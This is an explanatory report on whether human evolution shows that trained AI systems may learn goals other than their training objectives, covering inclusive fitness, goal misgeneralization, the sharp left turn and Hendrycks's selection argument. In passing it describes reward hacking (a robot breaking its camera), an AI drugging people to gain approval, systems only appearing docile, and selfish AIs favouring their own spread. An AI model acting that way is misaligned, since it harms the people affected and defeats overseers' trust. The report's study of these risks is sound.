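# Human evolution as evidence about the goals of trained AI systems

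## Natural selection, fitness and AI training

Human evolution is a standard example in the debate over whether advanced AI systems will pursue the goals their developers train them on. Writers on AI risk reason from what natural selection produced in humans to what training may produce in machines, an inference this report calls the evolution analogy. Judging the analogy requires a working knowledge of both processes, which have little in common on the surface. Natural selection worked on populations of organisms over millions of years, with nobody directing it. AI training adjusts the numbers inside a computer program over weeks or months, and engineers decide what counts as an improvement.

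### Natural selection

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858. The biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection*, rests on three facts about a species. Its members differ in body and behaviour (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

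Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. This repeats in each generation until most wolves have them. Darwin thought that many rounds of selection could produce even an eye, starting from a patch of light-sensitive skin.

The arithmetic for a single gene is short. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, and every animal carries two copies. Let p be the share of the new version in the population and q = 1 − p the share of the old one. Let u, v and w be the average reproductive success of animals with two, one and no copies of the new version. After one generation its share is

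p′ = (up² + vpq) / (up² + 2vpq + wq²).

If a new version of a gene starts at a share of 10 per cent and gives a 5 per cent advantage per copy, then u = 1.10, v = 1.05 and w = 1. Its share is about 10.4 per cent one generation later, but the gain compounds, and the share passes 90 per cent within a hundred generations. Selection does not always drive one version out. If animals with one copy of each do best, both versions persist. The formula does not include future effects, so a version's share in the next generation depends on which animals reproduce in this one.

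### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Biologists call an organism's reproductive success its fitness, and often measure it by the number of its offspring that reach adulthood. Some animals spend effort, or risk their lives, on young that are not their own, which is puzzling under this measure because a gene for doing so ought to disappear.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the biologist W. D. Hamilton started from the observation that parental care spreads because each child has a one-half chance of carrying the parent's gene for it. A full sibling has the same chance of carrying the gene, a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance, and a cousin has a one-eighth chance. A gene can therefore spread by helping any relative reproduce, provided the help is large enough given how distant the relative is.

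How large is large enough is the content of Hamilton's rule. A behaviour spreads by natural selection if

rb − c > 0,

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own (c = 1) and thereby lets her full sister raise three more (b = 3). Relatedness is 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. That is above zero, and helping spreads.

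Counting copies of a rare gene for helping gives the same result. The chick that the bird gave up would have carried the gene with probability one-half, so she loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries it with probability one-half, and each of the three extra chicks then inherits it with probability one-half, so she gains three-quarters of a copy. If the recipient were a half-sister, the rule would give 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 and the gene would decline. If the recipient were a cousin, the gene would spread only if she raised more than eight extra chicks.

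Field biologists have measured the quantities in the rule. In the long-tailed tit, a small songbird, some adults help to feed the broods of others, and these helpers are less likely to survive afterwards. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that a helper's relatedness to the brood averages only 0.16. The benefits to relatives, weighted by relatedness, still exceeded the cost.

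Inclusive fitness, a quantity Hamilton introduced, is an organism's effect on the passing on of its genes, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives. Hamilton calculated it by counting the organism's own adult offspring, excluding the effects of help or harm from neighbours, and adding the organism's effects on those neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to the neighbour. In an insect colony, larvae that survive because workers rear them therefore count toward the workers' inclusive fitness rather than the queen's.

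Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that inclusive fitness calculations work only if each organism's reproductive success is the sum of separate contributions, which is unlikely to be exactly true in a real population. He argues that it is approximately true where selection is weak, the condition under which Hamilton expected complex adaptations to arise. Birch also grants the critics that the most general form of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology, which classifies explanations of social behaviour but does not predict that behaviour.

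In his own summary, Hamilton wrote that where his model holds, he expected selection to produce animals that behave so that each "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" matters a good deal for the evolution analogy, because a bird that feeds her sister's chicks need have no idea of relatedness. She only needs a habit that usually benefited kin in the past, such as feeding chicks near the place where she hatched.

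### Adaptation and adaptationism

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised its bearers' reproductive success in the past, so a polar bear's white coat is still an adaptation in a zoo, where it no longer helps the bear hunt. A useful trait need not be an adaptation, and some traits are by-products. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and nobody thinks redness itself helped anyone reproduce.

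Adaptationism is the practice of explaining traits chiefly as products of natural selection for their present or past use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Adaptationism* distinguishes three versions of it. Empirical adaptationists believe that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that it suffices to explain most visible traits. Explanatory adaptationists believe that the apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology and that selection answers it, which someone can accept while thinking that most traits have other causes. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that biologists should look for an adaptation first, even if they end up not finding one.

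Pluralists, who hold the rival view, give weight to chance, to the accidents of a lineage's history and to the limits that genes and embryonic development set on what selection can work with. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of modern evolutionary theory, were already on opposite sides around 1930. Much of the dispute is about evidence. When a model of the optimal trait fails to fit the real animal, a committed empirical adaptationist concludes that the model left something out and builds another. A pluralist may take the same misfit as a sign that selection did not shape the trait. This dispute matters for the evolution analogy because the argument depends on some account of where human desires came from.

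### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is too many to set by hand, so developers choose a measure of how badly the network performs, called the loss, and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the parameters to reduce it.

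In his lecture notes, Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: put it down, let it roll a little, stop it, repeat. The position of the ball stands for the current parameters and the height of the ground for the loss. In symbols, each parameter θ changes at every step according to

θ → θ − ε × (slope of the loss at θ),

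where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is (θ − 3)², θ starts at 0 and ε is 0.1. The slope there is −6, so θ moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next slope is −4.8, θ moves to 1.08, and the loss is down to about 3.7. A real training run does this for all the parameters at once, and it usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at a time.

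Like natural selection, the training procedure cannot look ahead, and it can settle in a local minimum of the loss rather than the lowest one. It can also reinforce any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not the developers intended it. In Hanada's example, a network learns to tell dogs from cats on a set of pictures in which several huskies stand in snow. The rule "snow means dog" can lower the loss on those pictures, but it will misclassify cats in snow.

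Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually begins with pretraining on text. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If it gave that word 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave it 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6. Predicting text well takes a wide range of skills. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, picked up some ability to translate because its training text happened to include French phrases alongside their English meanings, and an ability to translate helps to predict such text.

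A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. It may follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further, and a major method is reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, some procedure scores the response with a number called the reward, and the parameters shift so as to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest version, as Hanada derives it, the update for each response is

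reward × (the direction in parameter space that makes this response more probable).

The score in a video game can serve as the reward. To train a system for conversation, developers often collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the system's answers.

In the formula, the reward is a multiplier on a change to the model's parameters, although the word suggests a treat that the system receives and enjoys. The update works even if the model has no representation of the reward, just as a bird's genes can spread without her knowing about relatedness. Training may still lead some systems to represent the reward and aim at it.

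### Intention, training objective and learned goal

Three things are easy to run together under the phrase "what the AI is trained to do".

The designers' intention is what they want the system to do. The training objective is the loss or reward that training uses to adjust the system. The learned goal is what the trained system actually steers towards, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

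The developers' intention, the training objective and the system's learned goal can differ in two ways. First, the objective may capture the intention badly. Hanada describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it detects no rubbish, and which can collect that reward by breaking its own camera. Second, the objective may be just what the developers wanted, but the system may still end up pursuing something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the problem of matching the objective to the intention "outer alignment" and the problem of matching the learned goal to the objective "inner alignment". Most of the field now uses these names.

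Hubinger and colleagues caution that a thing can be well suited to a purpose without having a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, not because it is pursuing anything. Many trained networks are plausibly like that, including those that classify images. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned goal a "mesa-objective", but they apply the term only to systems that search internally through possible actions or plans and pick those that score well by some standard of their own. This report uses "learned goal" more loosely, to cover any system that reliably steers towards an outcome, however it does so.

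The video game CoinRun shows how a learned goal can differ from the training objective even when the objective is correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test for game-playing agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and the developers want the agent to get it, so the objective matches their intention.

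*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, uses two reward functions to represent two goals that an agent might have after training. One gives a reward of 1 when the agent gets the coin, and the other gives a reward of 1 when it reaches the right-hand end.

| What happens in the level | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent gets there | 1 | 1 |
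| Coin at the end, agent hits an obstacle and dies | 0 | 0 |
| Coin halfway, agent takes it and the level stops | 1 | 0 |
| Coin halfway, agent runs past it to the end | 0 | 1 |

Training contains only the kinds of levels in the top two rows, where the columns are identical. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the right-hand end can play every training level the same way and earn the same reward. A developer who had only the training record, even one that included every move, could not tell which agent the training had produced.

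When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent acquires, for instance which is easier for the network to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agents were pursuing a proxy, a goal that had coincided with the reward during training.

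The evolution analogy treats inclusive fitness as the objective of natural selection, though critics dispute whether natural selection has an objective in the same sense as AI training does. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but it produced people who mostly pursue other things, such as food and love. The argument is that training an AI system on an objective may likewise produce a system that learns a different goal.

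## The argument from human evolution and its four versions

The evolution analogy grew out of a dispute among researchers of human behaviour. In the 1980s, many scientists who applied Darwin's theory to people tested whether a custom raised the reproductive success of those who followed it. Crook and Crook, for instance, studied Tibetan polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several men. In 1988 they wrote that the central Darwinian prediction was that people try, "consciously or unconsciously", to optimise their reproductive success. Robin Dunbar suggested the same year that the varied social behaviour of a species could follow from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible.

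### Organisms as adaptation-executers

Symons (1990) replied in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that no brain could work by such a rule. A chess program containing only the instruction "win" could not play, because the instruction does not specify any move. Selection can only build machinery, such as the human taste for sugar, that does particular jobs in response to particular cues.

Symons's most striking example is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had only recently reached them, yet about half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day, all for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons argued that human brain chemistry evolved without these drugs,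 so there was never a reason to expect smoking to increase fitness. A researcher who believes that people maximise their fitness would have to look for some hidden benefit. Symons added that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that most of them choose this consciously.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that people mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's own because they confuse two levels. Feedback makes the evolutionary process look a little like a goal-seeker, while minds contain some real goal-seeking machinery. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, and selection assembled them under earlier conditions, uninfluenced by what this individual would meet. Its behaviour therefore promotes fitness only where present conditions happen to resemble the earlier ones.

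LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their best-known formulation, that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In the wiki's example, if taste buds maximised fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

In all of this, Symons, Tooby and Cosmides were giving advice about research methods. They wanted their colleagues to study psychological mechanisms instead of correlating customs with numbers of children. They did not present human behaviour as an optimiser's failure to achieve its goal, and Tooby and Cosmides would have resisted that description. They accepted talk of fitness-maximising as an aid to thought, as long as everyone remembered it was a metaphor.

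### From biology to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the idea to readers interested in AI in a blog essay published on 11 November 2007. He used the biologists' phrase as its title, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*.

Twelve years later, Hubinger and colleagues put the comparison in machine learning terms, with evolution as the training procedure and inclusive fitness as the training objective. Plants and many other organisms just carry out responses that selection has favoured. Human brains also search through possible plans, so they can produce behaviour with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. People judge those plans by their own standards, which hardly ever include how common their gene versions are in the population. A new plan can therefore score very badly on fitness. Hubinger and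 colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

Hubinger and colleagues also warned that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, made this central to a forecast he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will increase sharply, until it has mastered fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares argues that, as this happens, the good behaviour that training had produced will turn out to be shallow.

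Soares's "central analogy" is the descent of humans from apes. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of inclusive fitness, because they cannot follow the reasoning that connects these behaviors to it. Humans eventually could, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. Soares's essay set off a long argument. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, lists a 2023 piece by Quintin Pope, who denies that evolution provides any evidence for a sharp left turn.

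The analogy reached its largest audience through Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. A developer runs a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers and cannot tell from the result what the system will do. Evolution shows how strange the products of such a procedure can be. Nobody who knew only that traits spread when they help survival and reproduction would have predicted the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier to see and slower to escape.

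The next step concerns desires. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favoured those who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than giving people a desire for calories as such. Once humans had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. The book gives ice cream and sex with contraception as similar examples, though critics dispute how well the evidence supports its account of ice cream. AI training is also indirect, because developers cannot insert a wish to be helpful and instead reward outputs that people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce some inner preference that fits the training situation. They think a more powerful AI could satisfy that preference with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

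The summary also describes a different kind of failure, in which an AI drugs people so that they express happiness. If developers train a system on expressions of approval, an AI that forces people to produce those expressions is pursuing something very close to its training objective, and the fault lies in the objective. The human counterpart would be a person who set out to maximise copies of their genes. The evolution analogy supports only the fear that a trained AI will develop a strange inner preference.

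The analogy is now ordinary teaching material. Hanada calls humans a "famous example" of the inner alignment problem in his lecture notes for physicists. He explains that evolution optimised humans for leaving offspring, but they act on their own objectives, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. Those objectives agreed with leaving offspring in the ancestral environment but no longer do. As evidence, he cites contraception and the taste for sweet food, which now makes people overweight.

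### The premises

Writers usually tell the argument as a story. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, namely whatever it was about selection that produced this result.
4. So the learned goals of trained AI systems will differ from their training objectives.

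Tooby and Cosmides accepted the wording of the first premise only as a metaphor, but in the argument it is meant literally. This is a little awkward, because the second premise is their own conclusion.

The second premise could be about what people aim at or about how many descendants they end up with. Soares means the former. He asks the reader to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same evolutionary function more efficiently. The offer also adjusts their attractiveness so that they lose nothing with potential mates. Someone who aimed at fitness would accept at once, but Soares is confident that most people would not. One reader answered that if humans ever colonise the galaxy, they will have spread their genes better than any other animal. That may be so, but it would not show that people aim at fitness, because a species can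 multiply enormously without any of its members caring about genes.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that evolution and AI training are both indirect, in that each favours whatever inner drives happen to produce the right behaviour and neither can write in a drive of its choice. Someone who accepts that may still think that a different feature of evolution explains why humans lack fitness as a goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that people had no concept of inclusive fitness until quite recently, so selection could not attach their motivation to it. AI systems will plausibly have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty much earlier in their development. If humans lack fitness as a goal only because they lacked the concept, then AI training does not share the feature of evolution that explains the human result.

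Even if all three premises are true, a comparison with one other process cannot justify the word "will" in the conclusion. Writers who use the analogy draw at least four conclusions from it, and these need quite different support.

### Four conclusions

**A gap is possible.** This is the modest conclusion Hubinger and colleagues meant by an "existence proof". One real case of an optimising process whose product pursues a different goal is enough to show that this can happen, provided nothing about AI training rules it out. For AI, the point hardly depends on biology any more, because the game-playing agents in experiments by Langosco and colleagues ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, showing that a trained network's learned goal can differ from its training objective. Humans add a case in which the product is a general planner that can understand the process that made it and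 still does not adopt that process's objective.

**The learned goal is hard to predict.** This version is about what engineers can know. Yudkowsky and Soares state it strongly, writing that training shapes an AI's eventual concerns in a complicated way, "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of their book, and doubts that an observer can learn nothing from prior selection.

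The human case supports unpredictability only if a well-informed observer of our ancestors could not have predicted the outcome. The evidence on this looks mixed. Such an observer could have listed food, sex and children as likely human desires, because all three were linked to reproduction. Sucralose would have been much harder to foresee, because it depended on chemistry that did not exist yet. The book's examples therefore give better support to the claim that nobody can foresee what a creature will do with its desires once it has new powers than to the claim that nobody can foresee the desires themselves.

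**A gap is probable.** Yudkowsky and Soares write that "AI companies won't get what they trained for" and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will be aligned with ours. They argue this partly from unpredictability. If training could produce any of an enormous number of preferences, and nothing favours the ones the developers hoped for, then those are very unlikely to result. But training does favour some preferences over others, since it rewards the behaviour they lead to. The dispute is over whether it favours the intended preferences enough, which cannot be settled by counting the possible ones.

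Hanson objects that this reasoning applies equally to our human descendants. Selection and learning will change them too, including through culture, which can alter what people want quite quickly. If such change makes later values unpredictable, and unpredictable values are almost never good, then we should fear our descendants as much as AI. A commenter on his review replies that most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin it, but changes by a competent designer need not. This is a fair reply for descendants who deliberately pass on what they value. AI training, though, seems to resemble both random changes and the work of a designer.

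A claim about how likely AI systems are to adopt their training objective needs support from either a base rate or a causal explanation. Estimating a base rate would require counting how often the products of optimising processes adopted the objective across many cases, and human evolution is only one case. A causal explanation would have to show why humans did not come to pursue fitness, with evidence that the same thing happens in AI training. The causal approach looks more promising, but it depends on the third premise.

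**The gap becomes harmful as capability grows.** Soares cares most about this conclusion. In 2022, after much pushback, he separated three claims that people had been conflating.

The first claim is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things, which he hoped was uncontroversial. The second, which he granted was more open to argument, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness. The third is that AIs will not, by default, leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness. He endorsed this claim but did not defend it there.

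Critics had pointed out that people care about their children, which looks fairly close to caring about fitness. Soares replied that two goals can agree in ordinary circumstances and diverge in extreme ones. Most parents would still love their children if the children could somehow move from biological bodies to silicon, although no genes would survive the change. He expects an AI with great power to reach such extremes, where a small mismatch between its goals and ours becomes a large one. The sweet tooth is a smaller example of the same pattern. It did no harm among foragers, for whom sweet things were nearly always nourishing, but it stopped being a reliable guide to nutrition when people learned to manufacture sweet foods.

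Soares's second claim is conditional. It describes what would happen if an AI related to goodness as humans relate to fitness, so somebody can accept it while thinking that AIs probably will not. The claim also compares the AI's goals with goodness, whereas the numbered argument compares them with the training objective. The two comparisons are equivalent only if the training objective captures what is good. If it captures that badly, as in the example of expressions of approval, a system that learned to care about people instead of the score would have the kind of gap described in the fourth step and would be safer as a result.

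The claim about harm therefore requires not only a mismatch but also evidence that rising ability tends to widen it, and a reason to think that nothing else will hold the AI back. Soares describes the common rejoinder that an AI will live among other intelligent agents who treat it better if they can understand and trust it, and that similar pressures made humans cooperative. He calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness comes from, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

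The four conclusions do not each include the one before, and evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the next. A gap could be entirely predictable and still harmful, as when a developer knows that a system will flatter its users and releases it anyway. It could also be unpredictable and mild.

### Competition among AI systems

A different argument from evolution to AI risk often appears alongside this one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and it concerns whole populations of AI systems. He argues that companies and armed forces will compete by deploying AIs, and will keep and copy the versions that do best. He says this process will involve variation, heredity and differential reproduction, so natural selection will act on AI systems as it acts on animals. He expects it to favour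 selfish systems, meaning those that promote their own spread even at the expense of humans.

The evolution analogy compares natural selection to the training of a single system, and the worry is that the system will not pursue what training selected for. Hendrycks has almost the opposite worry, that AI systems will behave in just the way that favours their own propagation. Both could be true, since an AI, like an animal, can spread by acting on drives that have nothing to do with spreading. But evidence that humans neglect their fitness does not support Hendrycks's argument, nor does evidence of a ruthless market in AI systems support the analogy.

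The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think it resembles the domestication of animals more than evolution in the wild. Breeders can select animals for docility. Similarly, developers and customers can select for obedient and unaggressive AIs, even in a fiercely competitive market, so it is unclear that competition would make the systems selfish. How reassuring this is depends on whether people keep doing the selecting and can tell a docile system from one that only appears docile.

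## Does natural selection have an objective?

The first premise of the argument is that natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness. Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether selection optimises for anything, and they are debating two different claims. One is that selection raises a population's mean fitness, the average reproductive success of its members. This is false as a general law. The other is that selection produces organisms that behave as if they were trying to maximise their own inclusive fitness. This is more defensible, although biologists dispute how often it holds.

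### How selection can lower mean fitness

Suppose a population contains cooperators and defectors, which mix at random and produce offspring of their own type. Without cooperation, each organism would have one offspring. A cooperator gives up that offspring to provide benefits worth three offspring, spread evenly over the population. If p is the share of cooperators, each organism receives benefits worth 3p offspring, so a cooperator has 3p offspring and a defector has 1 + 3p.

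A defector always has one more offspring than a cooperator, whatever the value of p, so defectors spread. The mean number of offspring is

p × 3p + (1 − p) × (1 + 3p) = 1 + 2p,

which falls as cooperators become rarer. The share of cooperators in the next generation is 3p² / (1 + 2p). Starting from 90 per cent, the population changes as follows.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
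|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 3.70 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.85 | 2.85 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

A population almost entirely of cooperators has a mean fitness of nearly 3. Selection alone lowers it to 1, even in a stable climate. Trees are a plausible natural example. A plant with a trunk takes light from its neighbours, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another, and each has less energy left for fruit than the bushes they replaced.

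Mean fitness rises reliably in some models. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* lists the conditions: only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, the gene's variants differ only in their effect on survival, and the fitness of each variant does not depend on how common it is. If any condition fails, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls even though the fitness of every combination is fixed. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

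Biologists often picture evolution as a climb up a hilly landscape, where height stands for mean fitness, and they accept that a population may get stuck on a low hill. In Moran's model, however, the population stops on a slope, without reaching even a low peak, and in other models a population settles at the bottom of a valley.

### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can never fall.

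In 1972 George Price, a population geneticist, proposed a reading on which the theorem is exactly true but covers only part of the change. It gives the change in mean fitness that would occur if the genes changed in frequency while the average effect of each gene stayed the same. For one generation,

partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

In the first generation of the example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the mean is 2.8, so the partial change is about +0.03. This gain comes from replacing some cooperators with defectors, who have more offspring. But everyone's fitness also falls by about 0.10, because there are fewer cooperators to provide benefits. The total change is about −0.06, so mean fitness falls even though Fisher's theorem is correct here. Fisher knew of such cases and published one in 1941.

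Some theorists attribute the partial change to natural selection and the rest to a worsening environment. On that reading, selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, though other forces may outweigh it. Birch rejects this, I think rightly, because selection also made the cooperators rarer. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes gene frequencies. Birch replies that in cases like this one selection cannot act without changing that environment, so requiring a constant environment only restates the conditions under which mean fitness rises anyway.

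Price also left biology a more general formula, the Price equation. If parents pass on their genes without bias, then

change in the average frequency of a gene = covariance between fitness and carrying the gene / mean fitness.

A gene becomes more common if its carriers have more offspring than average, whatever the reason. In the example, the covariance between fitness and being a cooperator is −0.09. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 2.8 shows that the share of cooperators falls by about 3 percentage points, from 90 to 87 per cent. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) describes the equation as always true but not always useful, since the covariance often has no natural biological interpretation. The equation contains no quantity that has to increase over time, and it cannot forecast later generations without information about what causes the differences in fitness.

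### Organisms that look like maximisers

A population can fill with organisms that look like excellent maximisers while its mean fitness collapses, so the falling mean does not refute the claim about organisms. Each defector in the example reproduces as much as it can, given what the others do. It also follows Hamilton's rule. The organisms mix at random, so relatedness is zero, and helping would change a defector's inclusive fitness by 0 × 3 − 1 = −1. If cooperators directed their help to full siblings, cooperation would spread, as it did with the bird that helped her sister.

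Biologists who study behaviour routinely rely on the claim about organisms when they ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, and then check whether it does that. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain why the number of offspring cannot serve the same purpose. An animal's number of offspring depends partly on how its neighbours treat it. That treatment depends on the neighbours' genes, which the animal cannot change. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects that the animal causes, so it makes sense to ask which action would increase it.

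Alan Grafen tried to give this practice a mathematical basis in a project he called formal Darwinism. He represented an organism as if it were choosing a trait from a feasible set, and represented selection with the Price equation. He then proved that if every organism has the best feasible trait, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no feasible new trait would do better. He proved the converse too, and showed that where organisms differ in success, genes associated with success become more common. Grafen's 2002 proofs measured success by an organism's own reproduction. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the measure. Stuart West and Andy Gardner have argued on similar grounds that if organisms appear designed to maximise any one quantity, it is inclusive fitness.

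The opposing side formed in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson criticised the whole approach in *Nature*. They wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal. Nowak and colleagues replied the following year, adding that nobody had clearly stated what evolution is supposed to maximise, or in which process.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, focus on additivity, the assumption that fitness is a sum of separate contributions. A queen ant's reproduction may require several groups of specialised workers acting together, and experiments on microbes have found that the effects of cooperation do not simply add up. Such effects can make inclusive fitness hard to define, as well as making predictions inaccurate. If two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the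 extra each hunter caused, and neither hunter's inclusive fitness can be determined without deciding this.

Defenders of Hamilton's rule respond to this by calculating costs and benefits from a straight-line statistical model fitted to whatever happened in the population. The rule then holds in every case. Allen and colleagues object that the resulting numbers may not describe causes. They imagine a "nurse" that gives costly help to the least successful members of a population. If the help is weak, those members still do worse than average, so having a nurse as a partner is correlated with low fitness, and the statistical method classifies the nurse as spiteful. Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution does not, in general, maximise "inclusive fitness or any other quantity", and point out that gene frequencies sometimes cycle or change chaotically without settling.

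Much of this quarrel is about words. Birch and Okasha show that Nowak and colleagues were attacking a version of Hamilton's rule in which the costs and benefits are fixed features of a model, while their opponents were defending the statistical version. Each side was right about its own version. But the statistical version does not support the claim that organisms maximise inclusive fitness, because its costs and benefits depend on gene frequencies across the population, and inclusive fitness was supposed to depend only on what the organism does.

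Birch also finds a gap in Grafen's argument that is unrelated to social behaviour. Suppose every animal in a population has one copy each of gene versions A and B, and is better off than it would be with two copies of either. Every animal then has the best feasible trait, so by Grafen's links selection has nothing to act on. Yet after one round of random mating, half the offspring have two As or two Bs, and the population is no longer at the optimum. A population can also be stable when many of its members do not have the best trait. For example, the human gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists in regions with malaria because people with one copy resist malaria. People might later evolve resistance without the anaemia, but only if the right mutation occurs and the environment stays the same for long enough.

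The defenders have since weakened their claim. Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness is not well defined in a fully general model, but they keep it as an approximation and think the study of social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it. In a companion paper, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, they reanalyse models in which other theorists had failed to find maximisation. They argue that those models did not use Hamilton's definition, and that the approximation covers more cases than critics think. Birch would rather give up the search for a universal law and show for each trait that the conditions for maximisation were met.

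The first premise is therefore true only as a rough generalisation. Selection often produces organisms that look approximately as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, especially where fitness effects are additive and conditions are stable, but nobody has shown that it must.

### Whether fitness is a target or a measurement

Some critics of the evolution analogy deny that selection optimises for fitness, even approximately. They imagine a moth breeder who prefers pale moths. She starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, their colour determined by one gene with a pale and a dark version. She lets all the pale moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The share of the pale version rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, fitness, measured as copies passed on per original copy,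 is 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark version.

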